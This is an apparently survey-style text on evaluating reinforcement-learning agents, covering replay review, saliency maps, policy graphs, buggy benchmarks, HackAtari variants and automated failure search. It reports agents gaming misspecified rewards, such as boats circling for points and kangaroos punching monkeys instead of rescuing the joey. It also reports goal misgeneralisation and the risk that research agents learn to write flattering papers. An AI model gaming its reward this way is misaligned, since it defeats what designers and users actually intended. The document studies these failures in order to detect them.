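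Episodes with unusual states are worth watching even when their return is perfect. Suppose a CartPole agent keeps the pole upright while the cart drifts towards the end of the track. It may earn all 500 points only because the episode stops before the cart gets there. Reviewers also look for near misses, loops, long idle stretches, rapid switching between two actions, and the moment when a failure became unavoidable.

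Watching episodes is slow, so the sample is usually small. After 20 randomly chosen episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation behind the $3/n$ rule.

Developers can publish recordings so that other people can watch the same episodes, but the files are large. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels with three bytes each, so a million steps of Pong take up 94 gigabytes. *Exploring the synergies between transfer in reinforcement learning and procedural content generation* (Müller-Brockhausen, 2025) recommends storing a minimal trace instead, which contains the starting configuration, including the random seed and the environment's settings, and the list of actions. In a deterministic simulator, the same start and the same actions always produce the same episode, so anyone can regenerate the screens and rewards without the trained network. The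 trace for the Pong recording takes up about 8 megabytes, and regenerating the recording took 6% as long as training.

The method fails if the simulator is not quite deterministic. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, 5 in 100 replays differed from the original because of rounding errors. A physical robot can't repeat an episode exactly. A trace also proves only that these actions earn this score, not that the network chose them or that the developer published typical episodes.

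### Absurd strategies and faulty rewards

Watching episodes is especially good at exposing an agent that earns its reward in a way nobody intended. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on an Atari skiing game in which the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The game rewards this only at the end, so they added a reward at every step based on the skier's position relative to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed.

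In another of their games, Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than climbing does. One group of agents averaged 2,777 points, a normalised score of 0.91, without completing the level. The score alone suggests nearly human play, but a replay shows that the agents never rescue the joey.

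### Summaries of important moments

Long episodes contain many uneventful stretches. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, picks out short clips around the states in which the choice of action matters most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, the importance of a state $s$ is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent predicts after action $a$. Suppose a driving agent approaches its motorway exit and predicts a return of 90 for taking the exit and 40 for driving past it. The importance is 50. On an empty stretch of road, where changing lanes makes almost no difference, the predictions might be 90 and 89, for an importance of 1.

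The program runs the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips as a summary. Whenever the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the program replaces the least important clip with one showing the new state and the moments just before and after it. The summary can end up with ten clips of nearly the same situation, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

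Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better from these summaries than from baseline summaries, and better still when the clips were more diverse. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance measures tend to pick out extreme situations, in which the agent risks doing very badly. Clips chosen this way are useful for a safety review but show little of the agent's ordinary play. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the critical moments.

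The formula also depends on the agent's own predictions. An agent that has not learned that ice is dangerous may predict 90 for braking and 89 for accelerating on an icy bend. The importance is then 1, and the summary will probably leave out the moment a reviewer most needs to see. Many policy-gradient agents don't make predictions for individual actions, so the tester has to estimate them separately.

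### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the output changes:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the original screen, $I'_{ij}$ is the same screen blurred around the pixel $(i,j)$, and $u$ is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes these numbers from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 1.5), the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$. The program repeats this for patches all over the screen.

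A high score doesn't always mean that the agent would act differently. If the numbers change from (2.0, 0.5) to (3.0, 1.5), the score is again 1, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the two numbers. Greydanus and colleagues used these numbers rather than the probabilities because the maps were sharper.

Researchers tested heat maps on agents with a known fault. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred action and trained agents to imitate the expert, so these agents could copy the answer. A control group saw random values in the same pixels and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the heat maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

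They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group. Without heat maps, 11 students picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 15 picked the copying agent. With heat maps, 18 picked the control agent and 8 picked the copying agent. The improvement is fairly large, but the same students answered both times, so some may have changed their minds because they had seen the videos twice.

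Heat maps can also help find the cause of bad play. Some of the team's Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps suggested that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts at all. So the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points for being caught.

### Changing the game to test an explanation

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected from 11 papers 46 claims about agents that researchers had supported with heat maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such explanations by altering the game state and checking whether the heat map and the agent's behaviour changed as expected.

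In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and destroys many bricks. When a heat map lights up at the tunnel, a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should light up too. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and found that the tunnel became brighter in some positions and dimmer in others. Mirroring the whole scene did not restore the pattern. The brightness evidently depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

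Another test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. This changed how many points the agent earned, mostly because it died earlier. But the display stayed almost equally bright on the map whether the alteration did a lot of harm or only a little, so the map correctly showed that the agent had an odd dependence on the display but not how serious it was.

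The third explanation, which seemed obvious from the heat maps, was that the Amidar agent pays more attention to enemies when they are close. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away made practically no difference. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

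### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained ordinary deep agents that averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for the human reference. Heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the only moving objects in the game. Based on the scores and heat maps, the agents appeared to play soundly.

The researchers had also built agents that were easier to inspect. These agents receive the positions of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

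This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In a sample of random play, the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball was 0.996. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to follow.

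Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the ordinary deep agents relied on the same trick by making the opponent invisible but leaving it in the game. The ball stayed visible, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN failed in much the same way.

A screen without an opponent looks unlike anything in training, which might confuse even an agent that does follow the ball. A second alteration avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it while the ball travels towards the agent. The screen looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), which also covers alterations to many other Atari games, reports that performance dropped here too. When Delfosse and colleagues withheld the opponent's position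 from their inspectable agents during training, the agents averaged 17.5 points and could also play against an invisible opponent, so following the ball is enough to play well.

The heat map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the agent's decisions. It didn't show what the network used the paddle for, and viewers assumed the agent played as a person would. In Greydanus and colleagues' map of a different Pong agent, by contrast, the agent seemed to attend to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. They inferred that it had learned a precise series of moves that beat its predictable opponent, which is plausible but would need the same kind of test.

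### Graphs of states and actions

A policy graph summarises what an agent does in each kind of situation. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) made such graphs for CartPole in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*. They translated the four state numbers into simple statements such as "the pole is falling to the left" and "the cart is near the middle". Each combination of true statements became a node. They ran each agent for 2,000 episodes and recorded how often it took each action at each node, and which node came next.

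The graph can show what the agent will do in a given situation, when it takes a given action, and why it did not take a particular action. To explain why the agent did not take an action, the program looks for a similar situation in which the agent usually does take it and reports how the two situations differ.

To check whether the graph described the agent correctly, Climent and colleagues used it to play. At each step, a program looked up the current node and took the agent's most common action there. With the original ten statements, the pole often fell. Those statements could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving, a situation the agent appeared to handle. After the researchers added two statements for it, the graph kept the pole up for 200 steps in 78.2% of episodes, compared with 78.7% for the trained agents.

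Two policies can succeed equally often and still make different decisions, so the researchers also let the agent and the graph take turns at random. This mixture succeeded in 73% of episodes, whereas a mixture of the agent and random play succeeded in under 6%. The graph's choices were evidently compatible with the agent's, though not identical, and the graph failed early more often. The method also requires someone to write a suitable list of statements, which is much harder for a complicated task than for CartPole.

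### Studying an agent like an animal

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from research on animals. They built ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and each food patch runs out for a while after the agent eats there. Its network has a memory of 512 numbers that it updates at every step.

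The researchers logged the agent's positions, actions and memory throughout each episode. In a new arena, the agent first made wide loops out from its starting point, then mostly travelled directly between food patches it had already found. The reward did not specifically encourage this exploration. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicted which patch the agent would visit next, and found that the agent tended to choose patches it had visited recently, where it had seen more food and fewer predators.

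Next, they fitted a linear formula to predict the agent's position from its memory, using the first three quarters of each episode for fitting and the last quarter for testing. The formula predicted the position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They interpret this as a sign of planning.

That interpretation goes further than the evidence, because an agent that keeps walking in the same direction also has a predictable future position. Even if the memory contains information about the future, the agent may not use it. To show that it does, a tester would have to alter the memory and see whether the route changes. The formula also did no better than chance unless training included an extra objective that required the network to estimate its current position.

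Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article with the same title, argue that complex tasks need this kind of analysis because many different strategies can earn a good score. In Pong, by contrast, they consider a high score safe evidence that an agent can return the ball consistently. That holds only while the opponent behaves as it did in training.

### Do the aids help people judge agents?

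In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each of four aids, choosing from the four goals every time, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

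| Aid | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description in words of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

The aid closest to simply watching the agent play worked best, but people using it were still wrong almost half the time. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. People using the heat map did no better than guessing. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, especially with the description in words, where "very confident" answers were right less often than guesses would be. Each of those percentages comes from only 31 to 58 answers, so small differences between them mean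 little.

Older results on heat maps are also mixed. In a Pac-Man experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), heat maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what the agent would do. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps in image classification and related tasks. The maps often made people trust the AI more without improving what people and AI achieved together, though they helped in some circumstances. The students in Greydanus and colleagues' survey may have benefited because the fault had a visible location, a row of pixels that should not have mattered, whereas a goal such as "survive" has no location on the screen.

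Many studies don't measure accuracy. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants answered yes or no when asked whether a heat map was reasonable and matched their own understanding. The Pong heat map would probably have passed that test easily.

### When reviewers disagree

Two experts can interpret the same replay differently. One may think a Breakout agent aimed the ball at a tunnel, while the other thinks the ball went there by chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the field has no standard methods for analysing agents' behaviour or comparing it across tasks, so there is no agreed way to decide which expert is right. More clips may not help if both explanations fit every clip.

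Atrey and colleagues suggest that an explanation should state which objects light up, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what it does as a result, so that an experiment could refute it. The two experts could then agree on a change where their explanations predict different behaviour, such as moving the tunnel to the other side, and count how often the agent sends the ball there. Some explanations are too vague to test this way. One of the 46 claims was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues could not see how any experiment could refute this.

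## High scores earned for the wrong reasons

An agent's average return can be precise, far above random play, and still misleading. The designer wants to know one average, and the tester measures another:

$$\text{wanted: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[R^*(x,\pi)\right] \qquad \text{measured: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\hat{R}(x,\pi)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a starting situation, $R^*$ is how well the episode went by the designer's standards, and $q$ is the mix of situations in which people will use the agent. The tester samples $x$ from $p$, usually the training conditions, and records $\hat{R}$, the return the program computes.

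These averages can differ for three reasons. The reward may poorly specify what the designer wanted, as with the skier that collected points by stopping between two flags. The simulator or scoring code may contain a bug, so that $\hat{R}$ isn't the reward the designer wrote down. Or the agent may have learned a shortcut that works only in training conditions. Running more episodes doesn't help with any of these problems, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

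### Rewards that miss the goal

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2016 article *faulty reward functions*, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The developers used the game in an internal benchmark for racing and assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it went in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, and earned a high score without finishing the race.

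The training algorithm worked correctly. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the points for targets had made going in circles the optimal policy. A better algorithm would only learn to circle sooner. For example, the full course might take 60 seconds and have 20 targets worth 10 points each, while a five-second loop in the lagoon hits three such targets that keep reappearing. Racing would then earn 200 points, and circling would earn 360 in the same time.

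Designers often add rewards along the way because an agent may never stumble on a single reward at the finish. They call this reward shaping, and there is a safe way to do it. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures progress, such as the distance covered along the course, and adds the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

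$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is set to 0 when the episode ends, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to where it was gains no bonus overall, because the bonuses around the loop add up to zero. This protects only against bad bonuses, and can't correct a main reward that leaves out something the designer cares about.

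The choice of reward can also decide which of two agents looks better. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) compared policies for Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their hidden role cards. Two of them learned from logs of simulated games. Behaviour cloning learned to predict the logged player's next action, while DQN learned from rewards, which Huynh defined in two ways. The "shaped" reward combined coin gains and eliminations with a bonus point whenever the policy chose the logged action. The "win-aligned" reward gave a point only when the policy chose the same action as a player who went on to win.

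| Policy | Shaped reward per episode | Win-aligned reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.04 | 3.38 |
| DQN | −0.29 | 6.74 |
| Random | −0.60 | 1.32 |

Huynh concludes that the reward, not the algorithm, determined which policy performed best. This is probably partly right, but DQN also trained for 1,000 episodes with the win-aligned reward and only 100 with the shaped one. In the 1,000-episode run, its learning curve rose from about 1.5 at episode 20 to 5.9 at the end, so the extra training presumably helped.

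A bigger problem with both columns is that the policies don't play Coup in the evaluation code Huynh published. The program steps through a logged game and takes the coins and eliminations from the log, whatever the policy chooses. Only the matching bonus depends on the policy's choices. The shaped reward therefore measures agreement with all players and favoured behaviour cloning, which learns to imitate them. The win-aligned reward measures agreement with winners and favoured DQN, which learned to imitate winners in the longer run.

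Huynh reports no win rates, so the study doesn't show which policy plays better. The error analysis gives some reason to doubt DQN. A player with ten or more coins must launch a "coup", but DQN chose another action in 151 of 181 such situations. To compare two agents trained on different rewards, a tester needs a measure that neither agent was trained on, such as games won against a fixed opponent.

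For some language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, the reward is harder to check than the task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in a survey of agents that carry out scientific research. A program can test an agent's code, but rewarding a sound scientific paper may require another model's opinion. The survey cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers by language models and penalised critical statements. An agent trained on such reviews would presumably learn to write agreeable papers. Its benchmark score would measure how well the finished policy did, but not whether the reward was sound, and outsiders can't examine a reward that the developers never released.

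### Defects in the simulator and the scoring code

A sensible reward is no use if the program computes something else. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent assigns electric cars to charging stations in simulations of Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which crashed the program, and the results still looked plausible.

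- Station failures and the agents' own random choices drew on the same random number generator. DQN used up to 64 numbers per learning step and the random agent one, so agents with the same seed faced different failures. In 42 pairs of runs that should have matched, the number of cars always agreed but the pattern of failures never did.
- The program clipped rewards to between −2 and 1 even when the experimenters had switched off the fix that the clipping belonged to. The "before" half of a before-and-after comparison therefore contained part of the fix.
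- The program scaled a distance twice. A 3,250-metre route in Rabat should have counted as 3,250/10,000 = 0.325 in the reward at the end of charging. The program had already divided the distance by 6,500, so it counted as 0.00005. This affected only the agents with neural networks. An agent that stored its values in a table received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the agents were training on different rewards.
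- The program counted a car that could not get a station as newly rejected every second. One DQN run recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode with only 75 cars, an inflation of at least 125 times.
- The documentation described a state of 17 numbers, including four about the stations' power, but the networks received only 13.

The benchmark included a random agent and a hand-written heuristic as controls that do not learn. Station failures are supposed to depend only on the seed, so these controls and a learning agent should all face the same failures. The controls were useful here because the three agents use different amounts of randomness and different parts of the code, so running them side by side can expose parts of the simulator that wrongly depend on the agent. Comparing scores would probably have missed most of these defects, since a DQN agent that ignores detours can still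 beat random play.

The rejection counts were plainly wrong, but it is less clear how much the defects changed the benchmark's conclusions. Moumni and colleagues ran 56 new simulations with and without the shared generator, and correcting it did not detectably change the result of an earlier comparison between two rewards. Networks trained with all 17 numbers chose a different action from those trained with 13 in about one in six of 499 recorded situations, but their outcomes did not detectably differ. With only seven seeds per configuration, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect.

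The audit led to a checklist of eight conditions:

1. Two agents with the same seed face identical events in the environment.
2. Switching off a fix also switches off all its side effects.
3. A known input produces a reward term within its declared range.
4. A car that stays rejected for several steps adds one to the counter.
5. The state has the same length in the documentation, the program and the network.
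6. For the same recorded step, every agent's reward contains the same terms.
7. With a fix switched off, the program reproduces its earlier behaviour exactly.
8. Each repair passes its own small test before the next full experiment.

None of these checks requires repeating a full experiment. When the team used the checklist on a new version of the benchmark, they found two more defects. In one, the simulator failed to release cars that had finished charging, so the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive recorded episodes. The checklist did not cover three other defects, including one that made the program simulate three traffic periods when its settings specified one. The checklist comes from a single benchmark, and nobody has yet tested it on independent code.

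### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can learn the wrong thing even when the reward and the code are both correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end but ignored the coin, picking it up only if it was in the way.

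In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An ordinary breakdown, in which the agent gets stuck or falls into a pit in an unfamiliar level, is easy to notice. An agent that has kept its skills still looks competent, and it may do more harm because it can use those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

Testing on the original levels could not have revealed the problem. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same actions there and earn the same return, so the training reward did not favour either goal. The modified levels separate the two goals because the agent can no longer satisfy both by the same route. They do not settle other questions, such as whether the agent looks for the end of the level or just keeps moving right.

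Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, used the same approach to test popular beliefs about Breakout agents. They rebuilt the game so a tester could start it from any arrangement of bricks, and trained one agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. The agent trained for longer averaged 777 points, out of 864 for clearing both levels. They then gave each agent one life and up to four minutes of game time per trial, with 30 trials for each arrangement.

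The agents did well when the ball started at unusual angles. The longer-trained agent cleared the level at least once from every angle except horizontal, where the ball bounces between the side walls forever. But when Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a tunnel through the wall, neither agent aimed reliably at the last brick. One kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen and the other to the centre column, wherever the tunnel was. The researchers rejected the idea that the agents had learned to exploit tunnels in general. Each agent had learned to make one particular tunnel, which is enough for a high score when every game starts with the same wall.

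### Making Atari games easier

The largest test of this kind is HackAtari, a collection of 224 variants of 33 Atari games, including the version of Pong in which Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. Most variants are meant to be as easy as the original or easier.

The researchers tested agents trained with six algorithms: DQN, two of its descendants called MDQN and i-DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. They also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of raw screens. All had trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames. The main comparison covered 32 variants of 17 games, with 30 episodes per agent and version. (C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.)

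Because a change to a game can also change what random play earns, they measured a random agent on both versions and subtracted its score:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the random agent's. In Pong, PPO fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent froze, while random play scored −20.6 in both versions. The change is $(5.6 - 38.6)/38.6 \approx -85\%$. At −100%, the agent does no better than random play.

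The table shows scores before and after for seven of the variants. The last column comes from a study with human players.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
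| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, a DQN agent that could cross a road full of moving cars 27 times didn't cross at all when the cars stood still. It may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which a stationary car never does, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Kangaroo also shows the reward problem described earlier, since the agents earned almost nothing when there were no monkeys to punch.

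Every algorithm lost a significant part of its score over the full set of variants, but there were large exceptions. IMPALA's average on the variants stayed above the level of an expert human player. It improved in Freeway and Star Gunner, and its score in one variant of Asterix rose from 3,543 to about 240,000. (C51 also gained there, and even random play scored nearly ten times as much, so the variant is evidently more generous with points.)

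IMPALA's average needs careful reading because it is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of the results. On the 15 variants that people also played, IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten, and it scored 0 in four. One of the ten, Bowling, is doubtful, since IMPALA's score there rose from 45 to 62 and counts as a loss only because the random agent's score rose even more. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may explain its relative robustness, but they didn't run an experiment to separate the effects of these from the effect of its different network.

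Agents that receive information about objects coped much better with changes of colour. One agent, which saw only masks marking the objects' positions, scored 96 in Boxing both before and after its figure turned red. The agents with decision trees lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants. But most changes to the rules or to how objects behave caused large drops, and all the object-based agents scored 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys.

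#### The study of 128 people

A variant counts as a simplification only if people find it no harder than the original. To check this, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept data from 128, excluding those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes that counted. After that, they played the variant for 15 minutes. Part of their pay depended on their scores.

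People improved in 13 of the 15 games, and in 11 of those by a wide margin. Their scores fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also gives a larger reward for each robbery. The researchers suggest fatigue as one explanation for the drop in Ms. Pac-Man, since most players were already getting worse before the maze changed. Whatever the reason, these two variants are weaker evidence than the others.

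The human data also have limits. With only about eight or nine players per game, the intervals are wide. In Frostbite, they were 167 to 2,834 before the change and 1,369 to 15,306 after it. The players were beginners with plenty of room to improve, and they all played the variant last, when they had had the most practice. They scored far below most of the agents on most of the original games. The study is therefore better evidence that the variants are playable than of how much easier they are. Even so, these beginners scored 2,431 in a version of Kangaroo where none of the six algorithms averaged more than 81.

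### Why easier variants are better evidence

A drop in score on a harder version of a game is difficult to interpret. If the cars in Freeway moved twice as fast, even an agent that had learned the right skill would probably be hit more often. On an easier version, such an agent should do at least as well as before, so a drop needs an explanation other than difficulty.

The difference can be put in terms of odds. After a drop, the odds that the agent relies on a shortcut change by the factor

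$$\frac{P(\text{drop} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{drop} \mid \text{sound skill})}.$$

Suppose that 95% of shortcut-dependent agents and 80% of sound ones lose points on a harder variant of the game. A drop in score then multiplies the odds that an agent depends on a shortcut by only about 1.2. If the figures for an easier variant are 80% and 10%, a drop multiplies those odds by 8. These numbers are invented, but they show that a drop is stronger evidence of a shortcut when few sound agents lose points, and making the game easier is a way to keep that share small.

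A variant that is easy for a person can still be hard for a network. Turning the Boxing figure red doesn't change the fight, but it gives the network an image unlike any it has trained on. A drop in score might mean that the agent identified its figure by colour, or that the unfamiliar colour disrupted its processing of the whole screen. Freezing the opponent in Pong avoids this problem. Another control is to train a new agent on the variant. If the new agent learns to play well, the algorithm can learn the variant, and the old agent's failure must come from what it learned in the original game.

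### "It was never trained for that"

Foley and colleagues consider it perfectly reasonable to fit a policy to its training environment if the agent will only ever run there. They therefore partly agree with an objection a developer might raise, that a drop in score on the variants isn't a fault because nobody trained the agents for them. The Pong agent that averages 18 points does beat the game's built-in opponent, and it is still accurate in the sense of earning a high return.

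Results on the variants refute the broader claim that the agent earns its points by following the ball. People make this kind of claim whenever they say that an agent "has learned to play Pong", and they rely on it when they expect the agent to cope with a different opponent. Foley and colleagues argue that testing claims about reasoning or generalisation requires more than running the agent in the environment where it trained.

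The Boxing agent's figure had the same colour in every training episode, so the agent could not have learned from its experience that colour was irrelevant. People know this from experience outside the game. It would be unfair to conclude from this test alone that the training algorithm is bad, but anyone who plans to use the agent where colours vary still has to know that it will fail.

It makes sense to choose test variants based on how people will use the agent, and to decide before the test which changes should make no difference. For a driving agent trained only among moving cars, a row of parked cars is a fair test. Driving on the opposite side of the road is a fair test only if someone intends to use the agent in a country where people drive on that side.

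## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Blüml and colleagues had to guess which changes to an Atari game might trip up an agent. A program can do much of this guessing automatically. In policy testing, the program repeats four steps:

1. Generate a test case, which is a starting configuration of the environment.
2. Run the agent from there.
3. Apply a test oracle to decide whether the agent passed or failed.
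4. Use the result to choose the next test case.

The two-hour search by He and colleagues for CartPole starting states from which the agent fails worked this way. The tester normally doesn't change the environment once the run has begun. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) explain in *MDPFuzz* that changing individual states mid-run can produce a sequence that could never occur.

### What counts as a failure

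Most studies use a simple rule as the oracle. A walking robot fails if it falls over, and a simulated car fails if it hits something or doesn't reach its destination in time. Even simple rules involve choices. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure in CartPole only when the cart runs off the end of the track, because this could cause damage. It treats a falling pole as a normal ending, so an agent that dropped the pole in every episode could still pass.

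A functional fault is a violation of a rule the agent should follow, and a reward fault is a return below some threshold. A driverless car that ignores stop signs commits a functional fault but not a reward fault if its reward depends on arriving early.

Testers of image classifiers often look for inconsistency, counting an error if adding a little rain to a photograph changes the label. Pang and colleagues checked whether this would work for a driving agent. They ran 1,000 ten-second drives of 100 decisions each, and at random moments forced the steering hard to one side. Overriding a single decision never caused a collision. With 10% of decisions overridden, 2.3% of drives ended in a collision, and with half overridden, 11.5% did. Because the car usually recovered, one odd decision is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous. Pang and colleagues therefore count only crashes as failures.

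### Ruling out impossible situations

A crash is the agent's fault only if different actions could have avoided it. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) points out that deciding this is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible plan. Testers have found several ways to avoid solving this problem in full.

One way to avoid testing the agent on impossible tasks is to restrict the situations in which it can start. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tested an agent that parks a car. Their program never puts another vehicle in the target space, and never starts the agent's car so close to parked vehicles that it can't manoeuvre. This works if the developers have thought of everything that could make the task impossible.

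Another way to check that a failure was avoidable is to run a second policy from the same start. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) counted a failure only if a separately trained, more reliable agent succeeded from that start. This is a form of differential testing, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists among the usual sources of oracles. The check is conservative because it discards genuine failures when both agents fail. The second agent for the driving task failed from 2.5% of random starts.

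In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) compare the same agent's performance from two starting states. As with the easier Atari variants, a good agent should do at least as well from an easier start $t$ as from a harder start $s$. They tested this on three Atari-like games by making obstacles easier to avoid. Suppose an agent gets safely across a road with six cars, but a car hits it after the tester removes one of the six and changes nothing else. The path that worked before would still have worked, so the agent could have avoided the collision.

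In symbols, let $V^*(x)$ be the best possible expected return from start $x$ and $V^\pi(x)$ the agent's own. If the agent does worse from the easier start, then

$$V^*(t) \ge V^*(s) \ge V^\pi(s) > V^\pi(t).$$

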